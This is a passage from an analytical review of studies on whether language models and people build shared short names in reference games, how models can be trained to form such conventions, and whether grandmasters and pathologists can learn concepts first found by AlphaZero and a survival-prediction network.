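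| GPT-5.2's reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground here, because accuracy doesn't rise steadily. But a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. More interestingly, accuracy no longer declines, which suggests that switching reasoning off caused much of the decline. With high reasoning effort, the descriptions also shrank from 663 content words a round to 327, although the whole conversation got less than a tenth shorter. One or two games are too few to settle the question, but they make it hard to accept the conclusion that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground".

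Nobody has tested the other differences separately. Jones and colleagues point to the difference in roles. Partners who take turns have to understand each other's descriptions as well as produce their own, so they have more chances to pick up each other's words.

Feedback after every choice probably matters more. If an AI matcher cannot make sense of a description and picks the wrong figure, it then sees which figure the director meant. The next time it receives the same 58 words, it can find the answer earlier in the conversation. The partners don't need to see the figure in the same way for this to work. The AI pairs' accuracy rose from 56% in the first block to 86% in the second, as one would expect if a single round of feedback taught them most of the answers.

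The tangram game also marks the figure that the director should describe, so the director can't lose its place in a list as GPT-5.2 did with the baskets. A simple experiment would be to mark one basket at a time and leave the rest of Zeng and colleagues' game unchanged. If accuracy stopped falling, the AI directors' trouble was keeping track of the order.

### Would two strangers have used the same words?

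Two copies of a model may use the same words because they have agreed on them, or because both would have used those words anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, devised a control that tries to separate the two. They call it a pseudo-dyad, a made-up pair of speakers who never met:

1. Take a round from one real pair in which they describe a certain figure.
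2. Find a round from another pair that describes the same figure, at about the same point in the game and, where possible, with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Put a speaker from each round together as if they had been partners, and measure how many words they share.

If one human pair settles on "the batman" for a figure and another pair settles on a different name, real partners will share a name for it, while made-up partners drawn from different pairs will share few words. If the made-up partners share as many words as the real ones, the real partners' history together has made no measurable difference.

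Wang and colleagues used recordings of 42 human pairs who had played a spoken tangram game, and had 45 pairs of GPT-5 instances, set to high reasoning, play a typed version. Each board showed 20 coloured figures. Partners could talk freely before each guess, saw whether it was right, and swapped roles after every success.

Human pairs found the figure in 99.8% of rounds and AI pairs in 95%. But the second time a figure came up, people cut their description from 29 words to 15, while GPT-5 cut its description only from 72 to 69. In almost a third of the human rounds, the matcher clicked on the figure without saying anything.

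Among people, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, and the odds of this were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in made-up ones. Among AI pairs, the share was 98% whether the pairs were real or made up. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's shared wording comes from a common style and vocabulary rather than from agreements between particular partners.

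The evidence that human partners agree on names is strong. The evidence that AI partners do is weaker, because GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, and two messages of that length about the same figure will almost always share something. Real and made-up AI pairs both scored 98%, so this measure could not show a difference between them. A second measure, which counts how often shared expressions occur in each round, did find a small difference. The made-up pairs were also matched more strictly for AIs, which had to be describing exactly the same piece, than for people, whose pieces only needed the same outline. The made-up human partners may therefore sometimes have been describing pieces of different colours, which would make their words differ more.

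Wang and colleagues also report that the AI pairs failed more often later in the game, and they take this as a sign that the pairs were not benefiting from their history. The way the games ended may explain this pattern better. Each figure had a two-letter tag that the AIs used in place of a mouse click, and a game stopped as soon as the director gave the tag away. All 45 games ended this way. Of the 905 rounds, 860 succeeded and 45 failed, which is one failure per game, so the failures are probably just the final round of each game.

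The control would be most useful in the games where Jones and colleagues' prompts led AI pairs to use short names, because the partners' descriptions would no longer overlap just because they were long. If made-up partners from those games also said "leaping dancer", that would be GPT-5's usual name for the figure. If they used different names, the original partners must have settled on theirs together.

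### Looking over each other's shoulder

In the studies so far, players could judge each other's understanding only from what the other said or chose. Poelitz and colleagues let some players see their partner's work in progress. A helper sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells a worker, who has 24 blocks to choose from, how to build it. Every puzzle uses the same four blocks in a different pattern. Forty people, half as helpers and half as workers, each did a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1 as their partner. In half of the pairs, the helper received a picture of the worker's progress after each move.

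Pairs with the shared view solved clearly more puzzles. Practice didn't help in either condition, even though the partners could in principle have ignored 20 of the 24 blocks after the first puzzle.

In the earlier experiments with human pairs that Poelitz and colleagues followed, people who couldn't see each other's work usually made up for it by talking and asking more. In their own study, the pairs without a shared view used about as many words as the others, and asked for and made fewer corrections. In one exchange, a worker asked the AI helper, GPT-4.1, whether a move was right. It answered that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went on to the next block without asking the worker to describe the board.

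GPT-4.1 also failed to carry corrections over. One person told it to place a block with horizontal lines, then to rotate the block by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person had to ask for the rotation again.

The partners' shared vocabulary was small and shrank over the puzzles. GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", where a person would say "the checkerboard". The people did most of the adapting. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it needed a number for each block to move it, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. Some helpers then began to use them too, with instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This was efficient in a way, but the person then had to remember the numbers or ask for a list.

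The study didn't test pairs of humans, so its comparison with people depends on older experiments that used different equipment. It also had only ten people for each combination of role and view, so it could have missed a modest effect of practice. The benefit of the shared view is large enough to take seriously, and it suggests a practical way to expose misunderstandings that neither the person nor the AI would have asked about, which is to let the person see what the AI has done.

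### What goes wrong between a person and a model?

One explanation is that long messages take a model no effort. People take time to type and read, so they have a reason to shorten their messages. A model has no such reason unless someone gives it one. This fits the AI pairs' long descriptions in all the games where nobody told the models to be brief. A general request for brevity isn't always enough, since GPT-5.2's prompt in the basket game already included one. Detailed instructions worked better for Jones and colleagues, and also in *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024), an earlier study that used a game with photographs. The best prompt in that study was an instruction to send shorter and shorter messages with consistent wording. But the lack of effort can't explain the mistakes in mixed pairs, because these persisted when GPT-5's messages were as short as a person's.

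Jones and colleagues prefer the explanation that people and models see the figures differently. Two partners can agree to call a figure "ice skater" only if both can see a skater in it. Two copies of GPT-5 see the figures the same way because they had the same training, and two people see them in roughly the same way, but a person and a model don't. A small result from Zeng and colleagues supports this. When they paired GPT-5.2 with a model from another company, either Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy in the last round was between 8% and 63%, compared with 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2. Again, they ran only one or two games of each kind.

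On the other hand, two copies of GPT-5 chose the right tangram only 56% of the time in the first block, so seeing the figures the same way gave them little initial advantage. GPT-5 may have been bad at making out the figures. If it described a triangle as being in the wrong place, its copy could still learn from feedback which figure the description referred to, but a person looking for the triangle would be confused. Researchers could test this by asking people which of the model's descriptions are accurate. If most are accurate and people still can't use them, it is more likely that the model sees the figures differently from people. An odd-one-out task with the same tangrams, given before any conversation, would show whether the model groups them as people do.

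Training may also teach models to answer at once when they should ask a question first. In the 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues examined a training dataset of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. Questions appeared in 14% of the better answers and 18% of the worse ones. The longer they trained an open model on this dataset, the less its questions and acknowledgments matched the places where people had used them. Training that only taught the model to follow instructions had no such effect. Judging answers one at a time probably favours answering at once, because a good question helps only in later messages, which the judge never sees.

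This explains the lack of questions in the logs. It fits the basket game less well, because the AI matchers there repeatedly asked for confirmation. Their prompt encouraged this but didn't specify when a question would be useful, which is harder to learn. A person stops asking about the rabbit's feet once it's clear which rabbit the partner means.

Some of the failures look more like poor record-keeping. GPT-5.2 described the wrong basket even though it had the whole conversation available, and GPT-4.1 presumably had it too when it lost track of the rotation. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes keeping the record outside the model, in three lists: names the partners have agreed on, names they are still negotiating and names they have ruled out. These lists would help a director stick to "scary rodent", but it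 would need another list to keep track of which basket comes next.

People also behave differently with an AI. They sent longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, and some matchers in the basket game stopped asking questions once they saw the answers didn't help. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people made less effort to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. Some of the gap between mixed and human pairs could therefore come from what people expect of their partner. Researchers could measure this by telling some players that their human partner is an AI.

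### Would experts fare better?

The players in these four experiments were online workers, undergraduates and people from an existing collection of recordings, and none took part as an expert. The closest to experts in this research are the English teachers whose lessons Shaikh and colleagues used, and they never talked to a model. All of the models now have successors, so the accuracy figures may well be out of date. The reasoning results also suggest that changing a single setting can alter these figures a great deal.

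The games also leave out the established vocabulary that experts rely on most. Researchers choose tangrams and odd baskets because nobody has a name for them, whereas a radiologist and a model both start with "ground-glass" and thousands of other terms, which the model learned from textbooks and reports. So they might do much better than a student and a model do with a tangram. The games are closer to what happens when the radiologist needs a name that isn't in the textbooks, such as one for a kind of shadow that keeps appearing on scans from one machine.

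An experiment on this could use scans of such shadows, with radiologists as both directors and matchers. One group would play with the model and a second group with other radiologists. The program would mark one scan at a time so that players don't lose their place. To check that any short names were specific to a pair, the researchers could compare them with names from artificial pairs, made by matching players from different games. They would also have to include new scans at the end, because a model that repeats the right names for 12 familiar scans may still fail to apply those names to other shadows as the radiologist would.

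## Can models be trained to settle on short shared terms?

A prompt can make a model shorten its messages, but the most effective prompts describe the game in too much detail to suit other tasks. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to shorten their messages. Neither of the two obvious training scores works alone. Scoring a model only on whether it is understood gives it no incentive to be brief, because a long description seldom fails where a short one would succeed. If the score measures only brevity, a one-word message scores best even when nobody understands it.

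### Success minus cost

A joint objective combines the two:

value of a message = *S* − *w* × *C*

Here *S* is the chance that the partner picks the right item, *C* is the number of words, and *w* is the drop in *S* the trainer would accept to save one word. The formula resembles the one that speakers use to choose a phrase in the model of how names spread through a community.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a director can call a tangram either "someone climbing stairs, with one foot well above the other" (ten words) or "stair climber" (two words), and that *w* is 0.02.

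| | Chance of success | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First round, long message | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| First round, short message | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46 |
| Fourth round, long message | 0.98 | 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 |
| Fourth round, short message | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91 |

The long message is better at first, and the short one is better once the partner has learned it. This holds for any *w* between about 0.004 and 0.05. If *w* were zero, the director would use all ten words in every round. If *w* were 0.1, it would say "stair climber" in the first round and fail half the time.

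### A model that changed after every message

In an early attempt, *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a small image-captioning network learned from its partner during the game. As the matcher, it read a person's description, chose one of four similar photographs and found out which was right. It then adjusted its parameters slightly before the next description. Over six rounds with 57 people, its accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. A copy that received the same descriptions but did not adjust stayed just above the 25% expected by chance, so the improvement depended on the network's adjustments, not only on people finding descriptions it could understand.

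A network that adapts this quickly can forget what words mean to other people. To limit this, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues added a penalty for changing the network's descriptions of unrelated pictures. Its accuracy on other sets of photographs fell by 2% with the penalty and by 10% without it.

When the network was the director and a person understood its long caption, it learned only that the whole caption worked. The researchers therefore broke each successful caption into its phrases and trained the network on those too. "A group of people standing on top of a sandy beach" then shrank to "a sandy beach" and finally to "beach". When they replaced the phrases with a simple length penalty in a simulation, the network just cut words off the end, reducing one caption about people on a beach to "a group".

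The directing test is weaker evidence of a shared name than the matching test. Its four photographs showed quite different things, so the network's partner could probably have picked the right one from "beach" alone in the first round. The network learned to leave out unnecessary words, but its partner may not have learned anything.

Adjusting a large language model separately for every partner is expensive, but it might be unnecessary because the model can take the whole conversation as input. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) found that GPT-4 followed people's shrinking descriptions almost as well as human matchers did, but none of the five models tested shortened its own descriptions without being told to. Later training has therefore concentrated on the director, who gives the descriptions.

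### Learning from television

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained two small open models, versions of Gemma and Llama, on examples of people shortening their own phrases. The examples came from 2,000 television scripts, in which characters keep mentioning the same people and things. The training had five steps:

1. A program found phrases that refer to the same thing and kept the cases where a later phrase was shorter. A character might mention "the guy who fixed my sink" and afterwards "the sink guy" (an invented example).
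2. For each later mention, the researchers made a pair of possible continuations. The preferred one used the short phrase, and the rejected one repeated the long phrase.
3. For first mentions, they did the reverse, so that the model would not say "the sink guy" to someone who had never heard of him. This gave about 21,000 pairs of both kinds.
4. They put a special marker before every later mention and trained the model to produce it in the right places, while keeping its other predictions close to what they had been.
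5. They trained the model on the pairs, making the preferred continuations more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The last step minimises

σ(*r*(rejected)) − σ(*r*(preferred)), where *r*(*y*) = β × log [P(*y*) now / P(*y*) before this training]

P(*y*) is the probability that the model gives continuation *y*, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. A more common method uses only the difference between the two *r* values, so it can succeed even as the preferred continuation becomes less likely. This is a real danger when the continuations differ by a single phrase.

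This training doesn't measure whether anyone understood a message or how much effort it took. The model learns from examples when people shorten their wording, and has to apply that in other settings.

The first test was a reference game without pictures. The director had to describe one of four everyday objects without naming it, so a dustpan might become "the flat thing with a handle that you sweep into". GPT-4o mini was the matcher, and each object came up six times. The original models' messages did not get shorter, and often got longer, as the game went on. After training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%. Both trained models began slightly less accurate than the originals but nearly caught up by the end.

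People shortened their descriptions to 17 characters. However, Hua and colleagues had excluded 35.5% of their human directors, who kept changing their descriptions and may have misread the instructions. The comparison therefore shows only that the models fell short of people who do settle on names.

In the second test, the models completed answers from real conversations about public services, such as social security. GPT-4o judged whether the trained or original version of each model used more concise wording. The trained Gemma beat the original 121 times and lost 45 times, with 299 ties, and Llama did about as well. But the test rewarded only brevity, and Hua and colleagues had chosen 481 places where the human had used a shorter phrase than before, so a model that shortened everything would also have scored well. The game is better evidence because the matcher had to understand the message.

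### Learning by playing

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer short messages that its partner understood. One copy of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the director, described photographs or tangrams, in sets of four, to another copy trained as a matcher. At each turn the director produced several candidate messages. The researchers paired the shortest message the matcher understood with a longer one or one that failed, and trained the director to prefer the first.

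This ranking has no *w* to set, but it may encourage risks. In the stair-climber example, the short message would win whenever it worked, which is 50% of the time in the first round. The long message would win only when it worked and the short one didn't, which is 45% of the time if the two outcomes are independent. The ranking would therefore slightly favour the short message in the first round, whereas the weighted sum clearly favours the long one.

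Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as matchers. Over the course of a game, the trained model's messages became up to 41% shorter, while success rose by 15%. People also responded faster than they did to models without this training. A version trained only on success reused its earlier messages in full instead of shortening them. When a version trained only on brevity played with GPT-5 mini as the matcher, accuracy fell almost to chance. These comparisons are good evidence for training for both success and brevity, although the benefit depends on the model. Messages from another model, Pixtral, shrank by only 13%.

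Hua and colleagues got shorter and steadier messages from examples alone. Wang and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they cite work from 2026 as showing that models need explicit cost-sensitive training to form conventions.

The tangram result contrasts with that of GPT-5, which did badly with people in a similar game, perhaps because it interpreted the figures differently. Vaduguru and colleagues first trained their model's vision on people's descriptions of tangrams, which may have taught it to recognize skaters and dancers where people do. The vision training can't be the whole explanation, because people preferred the fully trained model to one that had only that training.

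Jones and colleagues point out that the model was always the speaker and the human the listener. The human could pick a picture but, unlike the matchers in the original tangram game, could not ask a question or suggest a better name. The model learned nothing about its partner except which pictures she chose. The photograph version of the Gemma model also always wrote its most probable next word, so two partners who saw the same pictures in the same order and made the same choices would have got identical names. The human partner therefore had little part in making the names, although they suited what had happened in the game.

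### Rewarding the whole conversation

These methods score messages one at a time, so if a radiologist uses 40 words to teach a term, the score counts those 40 words but not how much shorter the term makes later messages.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a message by what happens after it. GPT-4o mini plays a user with a goal, such as an article to write or a maths problem to solve, and continues the conversation in several possible ways. The score is the average, over these continuations, of

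task success − min(λ × length of conversation, 1) + engagement

A language model scores engagement from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the length penalty, which never exceeds 1 in total.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original Llama model immediately writes one that also deletes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained model asks a few questions first. A judge who rates single answers for helpfulness scores the original model's program higher, but the new score is higher for the trained model's questions. This supports the suspicion that rating answers one at a time teaches models not to ask questions.

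Wu and colleagues report that their trained model performed tasks 18.5% better on average than a model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains are small. For instance, the share of programs that worked rose from 11% to 13%. In a separate test of question answering, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, compared with 10% for the original.

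The researchers then had 201 people each write documents with one of the models. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and finished about 10% sooner. One participant complained that the model had asked for information they had already given, which is a failure to use common ground.

Wu and colleagues did not measure whether people and the model came to share terms. Their method may not encourage this, because they recommend simulating only two further exchanges. The radiologist's term makes up for the effort of teaching it at the third use, so it would have to come up in both exchanges to be worth teaching.

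### What would it take to train a model for experts?

None of these experiments let a person and a model both shape the terms they used with each other. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues came closest, because their network could both learn a person's words and shorten its own, but they tested the two abilities in separate games with different people. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* studies a machine matcher listening to a human director, and leaves it to later research to combine this with a model that adapts its own speech. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) has groups of ten neural networks learn from each interaction as it happens, but reports results after two million interactions, which is far too many for a human participant.

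Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues introduce the problem with a patient who at first describes a medicine bottle in detail to a visiting nurse and after a week just says "back meds". The experiments also ended when the participants went home, so none of the models had to remember a name for that long. The language models relied on having the whole game in their input, so a program would have to save the agreed names and add them to the input next time. Someone would also have to decide which names to keep, because a name for a recurring shadow on a scan might be useful for years, while "the one we worked hard on last time" is useless a month later.

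The people in these tests were online workers describing or identifying photographs, tangrams and household objects, or writing blog posts and stories. Training with experts on their own cases would need a different measure of success. In a reference game, the computer can check immediately whether the matcher picked the right picture. A radiologist and a model reading a new scan may have to wait weeks for a biopsy result. If the trainer counted the radiologist's agreement as success in the meantime, training would reward the model for persuading her in as few words as possible. Vaduguru and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that a model could sell a product efficiently by leaving out what the buyer ought to know. The penalty for each word would also have to depend on how much the information matters. Omitting "triangle tail" from the description of a tangram causes at most a wrong click,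 but omitting "with a solid part" from the description of a ground-glass patch could delay a cancer diagnosis.

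## Can experts learn concepts that a machine found first?

Most concepts that researchers have looked for in models, or built into them, came from people. A machine that does a task better than any expert may group cases in useful ways that no expert has thought of. If experts learned to sort new cases the same way, they would share a concept that the machine found first.

Researchers have tested this most directly with the chess program AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human concepts in its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, names the players and includes more of their comments.

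### Preferred and rejected lines

AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead. A search program follows the network's suggested moves through several replies, returning most often to the lines that look best. By the end it has one preferred line and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line often has more of some quality than the rejected lines, such as more active pieces, and that this quality corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They can look for the direction without knowing what it stands for, whereas the usual probe or concept vector needs labelled examples.

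For each concept, a computer looks for the list of numbers *v* that makes this sum as small as possible:

|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + |*v*₃| + …

such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every *t* and *j*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move *j*. The constraint requires the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as every rejected line at every step. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the numbers in *v* to exactly zero, so the concept relies on few activations. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than those near it.

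A made-up layer with three activations shows how this works.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |
| After two moves | (4, 2, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | (3, −1, 0) |

The first activation is higher in the preferred line both times. If we require a gap of at least 1 between the two lines, the smallest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 1.5. Some such gap is necessary in practice because the constraint as Schut and colleagues print it also allows *v* to be all zeros, which would give the smallest sum but would not distinguish the two lines.

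AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. In that case, the researchers reverse the inequality. If AlphaZero rates two lines about equally, its choice may be arbitrary, so the researchers leave that pair out.

The compared lines are at most ten moves deep, so a single position gives only a few dozen constraints. In a layer with 16,384 activations, many vectors would satisfy these, and some would fit only the position they came from.

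Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people had labelled. The constraints held in 99% of new positions for concepts about whether a type of piece is present, 92% for themes from a set of strategy puzzles, and 76% for the concepts in Stockfish. The researchers also moved AlphaZero's activations along the vectors for the strategic themes, and the network solved more of the puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that the network uses the concepts, which McGrath and colleagues could not get from their probes. But nobody can run the same check on a new concept, because there are no labelled puzzles for it.

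To find new concepts, they searched 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games against itself. In each one, the final version chose a different move than a version rated 75 points lower did. Whatever explains the difference must be something AlphaZero learned late, when it already played very well.

### Can a second network learn it?

The search gives many vectors that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers apply two filters. The first tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples:

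1. They collect positions in which the preferred line scores higher on the concept than a rejected line at every step. These are the examples.
2. They pick a student, the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the examples. It can play chess but mostly misses these moves.
3. They train the student on some of the examples, adjusting it until its probabilities for each move are close to the final version's.
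4. They test it on examples it has not seen, and count how often it now picks the same move as the final version.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students who learned from examples of a concept improved more on that concept than those trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero at least 10,000 steps of ordinary training.

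The students also improved more on random positions if they had studied a concept than if they had studied random positions. This is odd if each set of concept examples teaches one specific idea. The examples may just be more instructive than average positions, perhaps because the right move matters more in them.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. It seems most were removed because every saved version of the program had already learned them too well to be used as a student.

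### Is it more typical of AlphaZero's games than of people's?

The second filter asks whether a concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network, and worked out the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from each set of directions:

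novelty = (error using *k* human directions) − (error using *k* AlphaZero directions)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Schut and colleagues also counted how many independent directions in the activations each set of positions covered. In the layer with 16,384 activations, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and those from human games covered 7,857. They take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. It is only a hint, because a direction need not be a concept, and the two counts were equal or nearly equal in two other layers.

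The novelty score also has a built-in bias. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so we would expect AlphaZero's directions to fit them better. Even a perfect score would only show that an idea is rare in human games. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely use it, because her opponents avoid it or because it is too risky in a timed game.

### Four grandmasters

The real test of novelty was whether very strong players would miss the moves. The four were Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024, Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion, and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They worked at home, in three phases:

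1. For two hours, each player chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts.
2. For an hour, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines and some alternatives.
3. For two more hours, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts.

An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes did not give a wrong reason for it. Each player saw about 24 to 32 different positions (36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice). The published scores are anonymous.

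| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, although the last barely did. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a move as "a very nice idea which is quite hard to spot".

### A bishop takes a detour

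In one of the positions, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on e3, near the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, but Black's pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7, which leaves the black king slightly weaker.

Several moves later, in one possible continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count this is a bad trade, since a queen is worth nine points and the other two pieces six together. White still comes out better with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if it were still on h7. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster agreed that the detour was clever because it provokes the pawn move.

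Players have long known that provoking a weakness like this can help. Schut and colleagues think the new part may be combining it with a queen sacrifice that brings an advantage only in the long run. In a second position for the same concept, which looks quite different, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes the pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

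Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, while improving one's own pieces. That description would fit much strong chess. They also computed which human concepts tend to occur with this one, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their map of these links connects 29% of all possible pairs of concepts, so a link is not very informative.

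### What did the grandmasters learn?

After studying, the players did better on eight of the 13 concepts tested, the same on three and worse on two. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain may still be significant with the larger figure, but by a much narrower margin.

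A bigger problem is that the grandmaster experiment had no control group, although the student network experiment did. Nobody took the second test without studying the solutions, or after studying solutions to unrelated positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, even though the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The players may also have noticed in phase two that the answer was often a slow, odd-looking move, and looked for such moves in phase three. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think that such experienced players look for unusual ideas anyway.

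Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, a control would have been easy to add. In phase three, each could have solved a few extra puzzles for a concept that only a colleague had studied. If they improved just as much on those, that would mean they had learned something about AlphaZero's style in general. Kramnik probably already knew that style well, since he had co-authored McGrath and colleagues' paper.

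*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess player's post on the website Lichess, raises a different objection. Players often know an idea and see that it might apply, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. In the bishop position, the outcome depends on one pawn at the end of a long line, so a grandmaster who chose e3 may have known the concept but been unable to calculate as well as AlphaZero. The players' notes give this some support. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in phase three and then chose another.

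Treating AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer is also debatable. In one drawn position, it chose a pawn move that forces an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong, adding that "an engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play". AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it chooses moves for an opponent as strong as itself, not moves that might trouble a weaker one. Here the grandmaster has a concept that the machine lacks, but the scoring counts using it as a mistake.

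The grandmasters learned the concepts entirely from examples, without names or descriptions. Kuhn's Johnny had no definition of "swan" either, but he had the word and his father's corrections. The grandmasters had solutions to study but nobody to ask. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected those moves.

The players would also find it hard to discuss a concept with each other if it had no name. We don't know whether two grandmasters would apply a concept in the same way, since no two of them studied the same one. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It makes it plausible that top players can learn something from AlphaZero in an hour, but it doesn't establish that they learned the 13 concepts.

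### Tumour cells in the fat

Pathology offers a better-tested case, in which the pattern has a name. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used 27,300 tissue slides from 3,652 cases to train a network to predict how long patients with bowel cancer would survive. Given two new patients, one who died of the cancer within five years and one who did not, the network would assign the first a higher risk about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also added information beyond nine features that doctors already used.

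The researchers wanted to know what the network was responding to. Features such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread explained only 18% of the variation in its scores, so they used a second network, which judges how alike two images look, to sort small patches of tissue into groups. Together, the groups explained 73–80% of the variation. The group most closely tied to high risk showed clumps of abnormal tumour cells right beside fat, which the researchers called the tumour adipose feature. After seeing examples, people could pick out such patches with at least 87% accuracy.

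This method finds a visible pattern that correlates with the first network's scores. Unlike Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero, it doesn't examine the network's internals, so the network may be responding to something else in the same patches. For a pathologist, this matters less than it might seem, as long as the pattern itself is useful.

L'Imperio and colleagues (2023) tested whether pathologists could recognise a feature that machine learning had found, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists looked for the feature in slides from 258 patients at another centre, without help from the network, and found it in 120. In 90% of cases they agreed on whether it was widespread (kappa 0.69). After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature died at about 1.55 times the rate of those without it, and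 those in whom it was widespread at about 1.87 times the rate. The 1.55 estimate is uncertain (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25), and all the patients came from one centre.

The pathologists' result is stronger evidence of a shared concept than the grandmasters' scores. Two people applied the same concept to the same cases, so we can see how far they agree. The concept was also tested against survival, which doesn't depend on the machine's output. If the pathologists had learned a meaningless pattern from the network, they might still have agreed on where it was, but the pattern should not have predicted who died.

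It's less certain that the machine found this pattern first. In *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, also from 2021, pathologists describe a similar pattern that they noticed during routine work. At the advancing edge of some tumours, cancer cells lay in the fat without the usual reaction in the tissue around them. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) define this pattern in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* as tumour cells touching fat cells directly, with no connective tissue or inflammation between them. They combine the published studies and conclude that the pattern predicts a worse outcome.

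The two definitions differ, since one requires direct contact and the other describes clumps of cells beside fat. A slide could be positive under one and negative under the other. Still, people and a network seem to have found much the same pattern separately. This makes it more likely that the pattern is medically important, and it may also explain why the pathologists could learn it. The pattern was visible on slides they looked at every day, and the machine's contribution was to identify it as important.

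### Did Go players learn concepts or moves?

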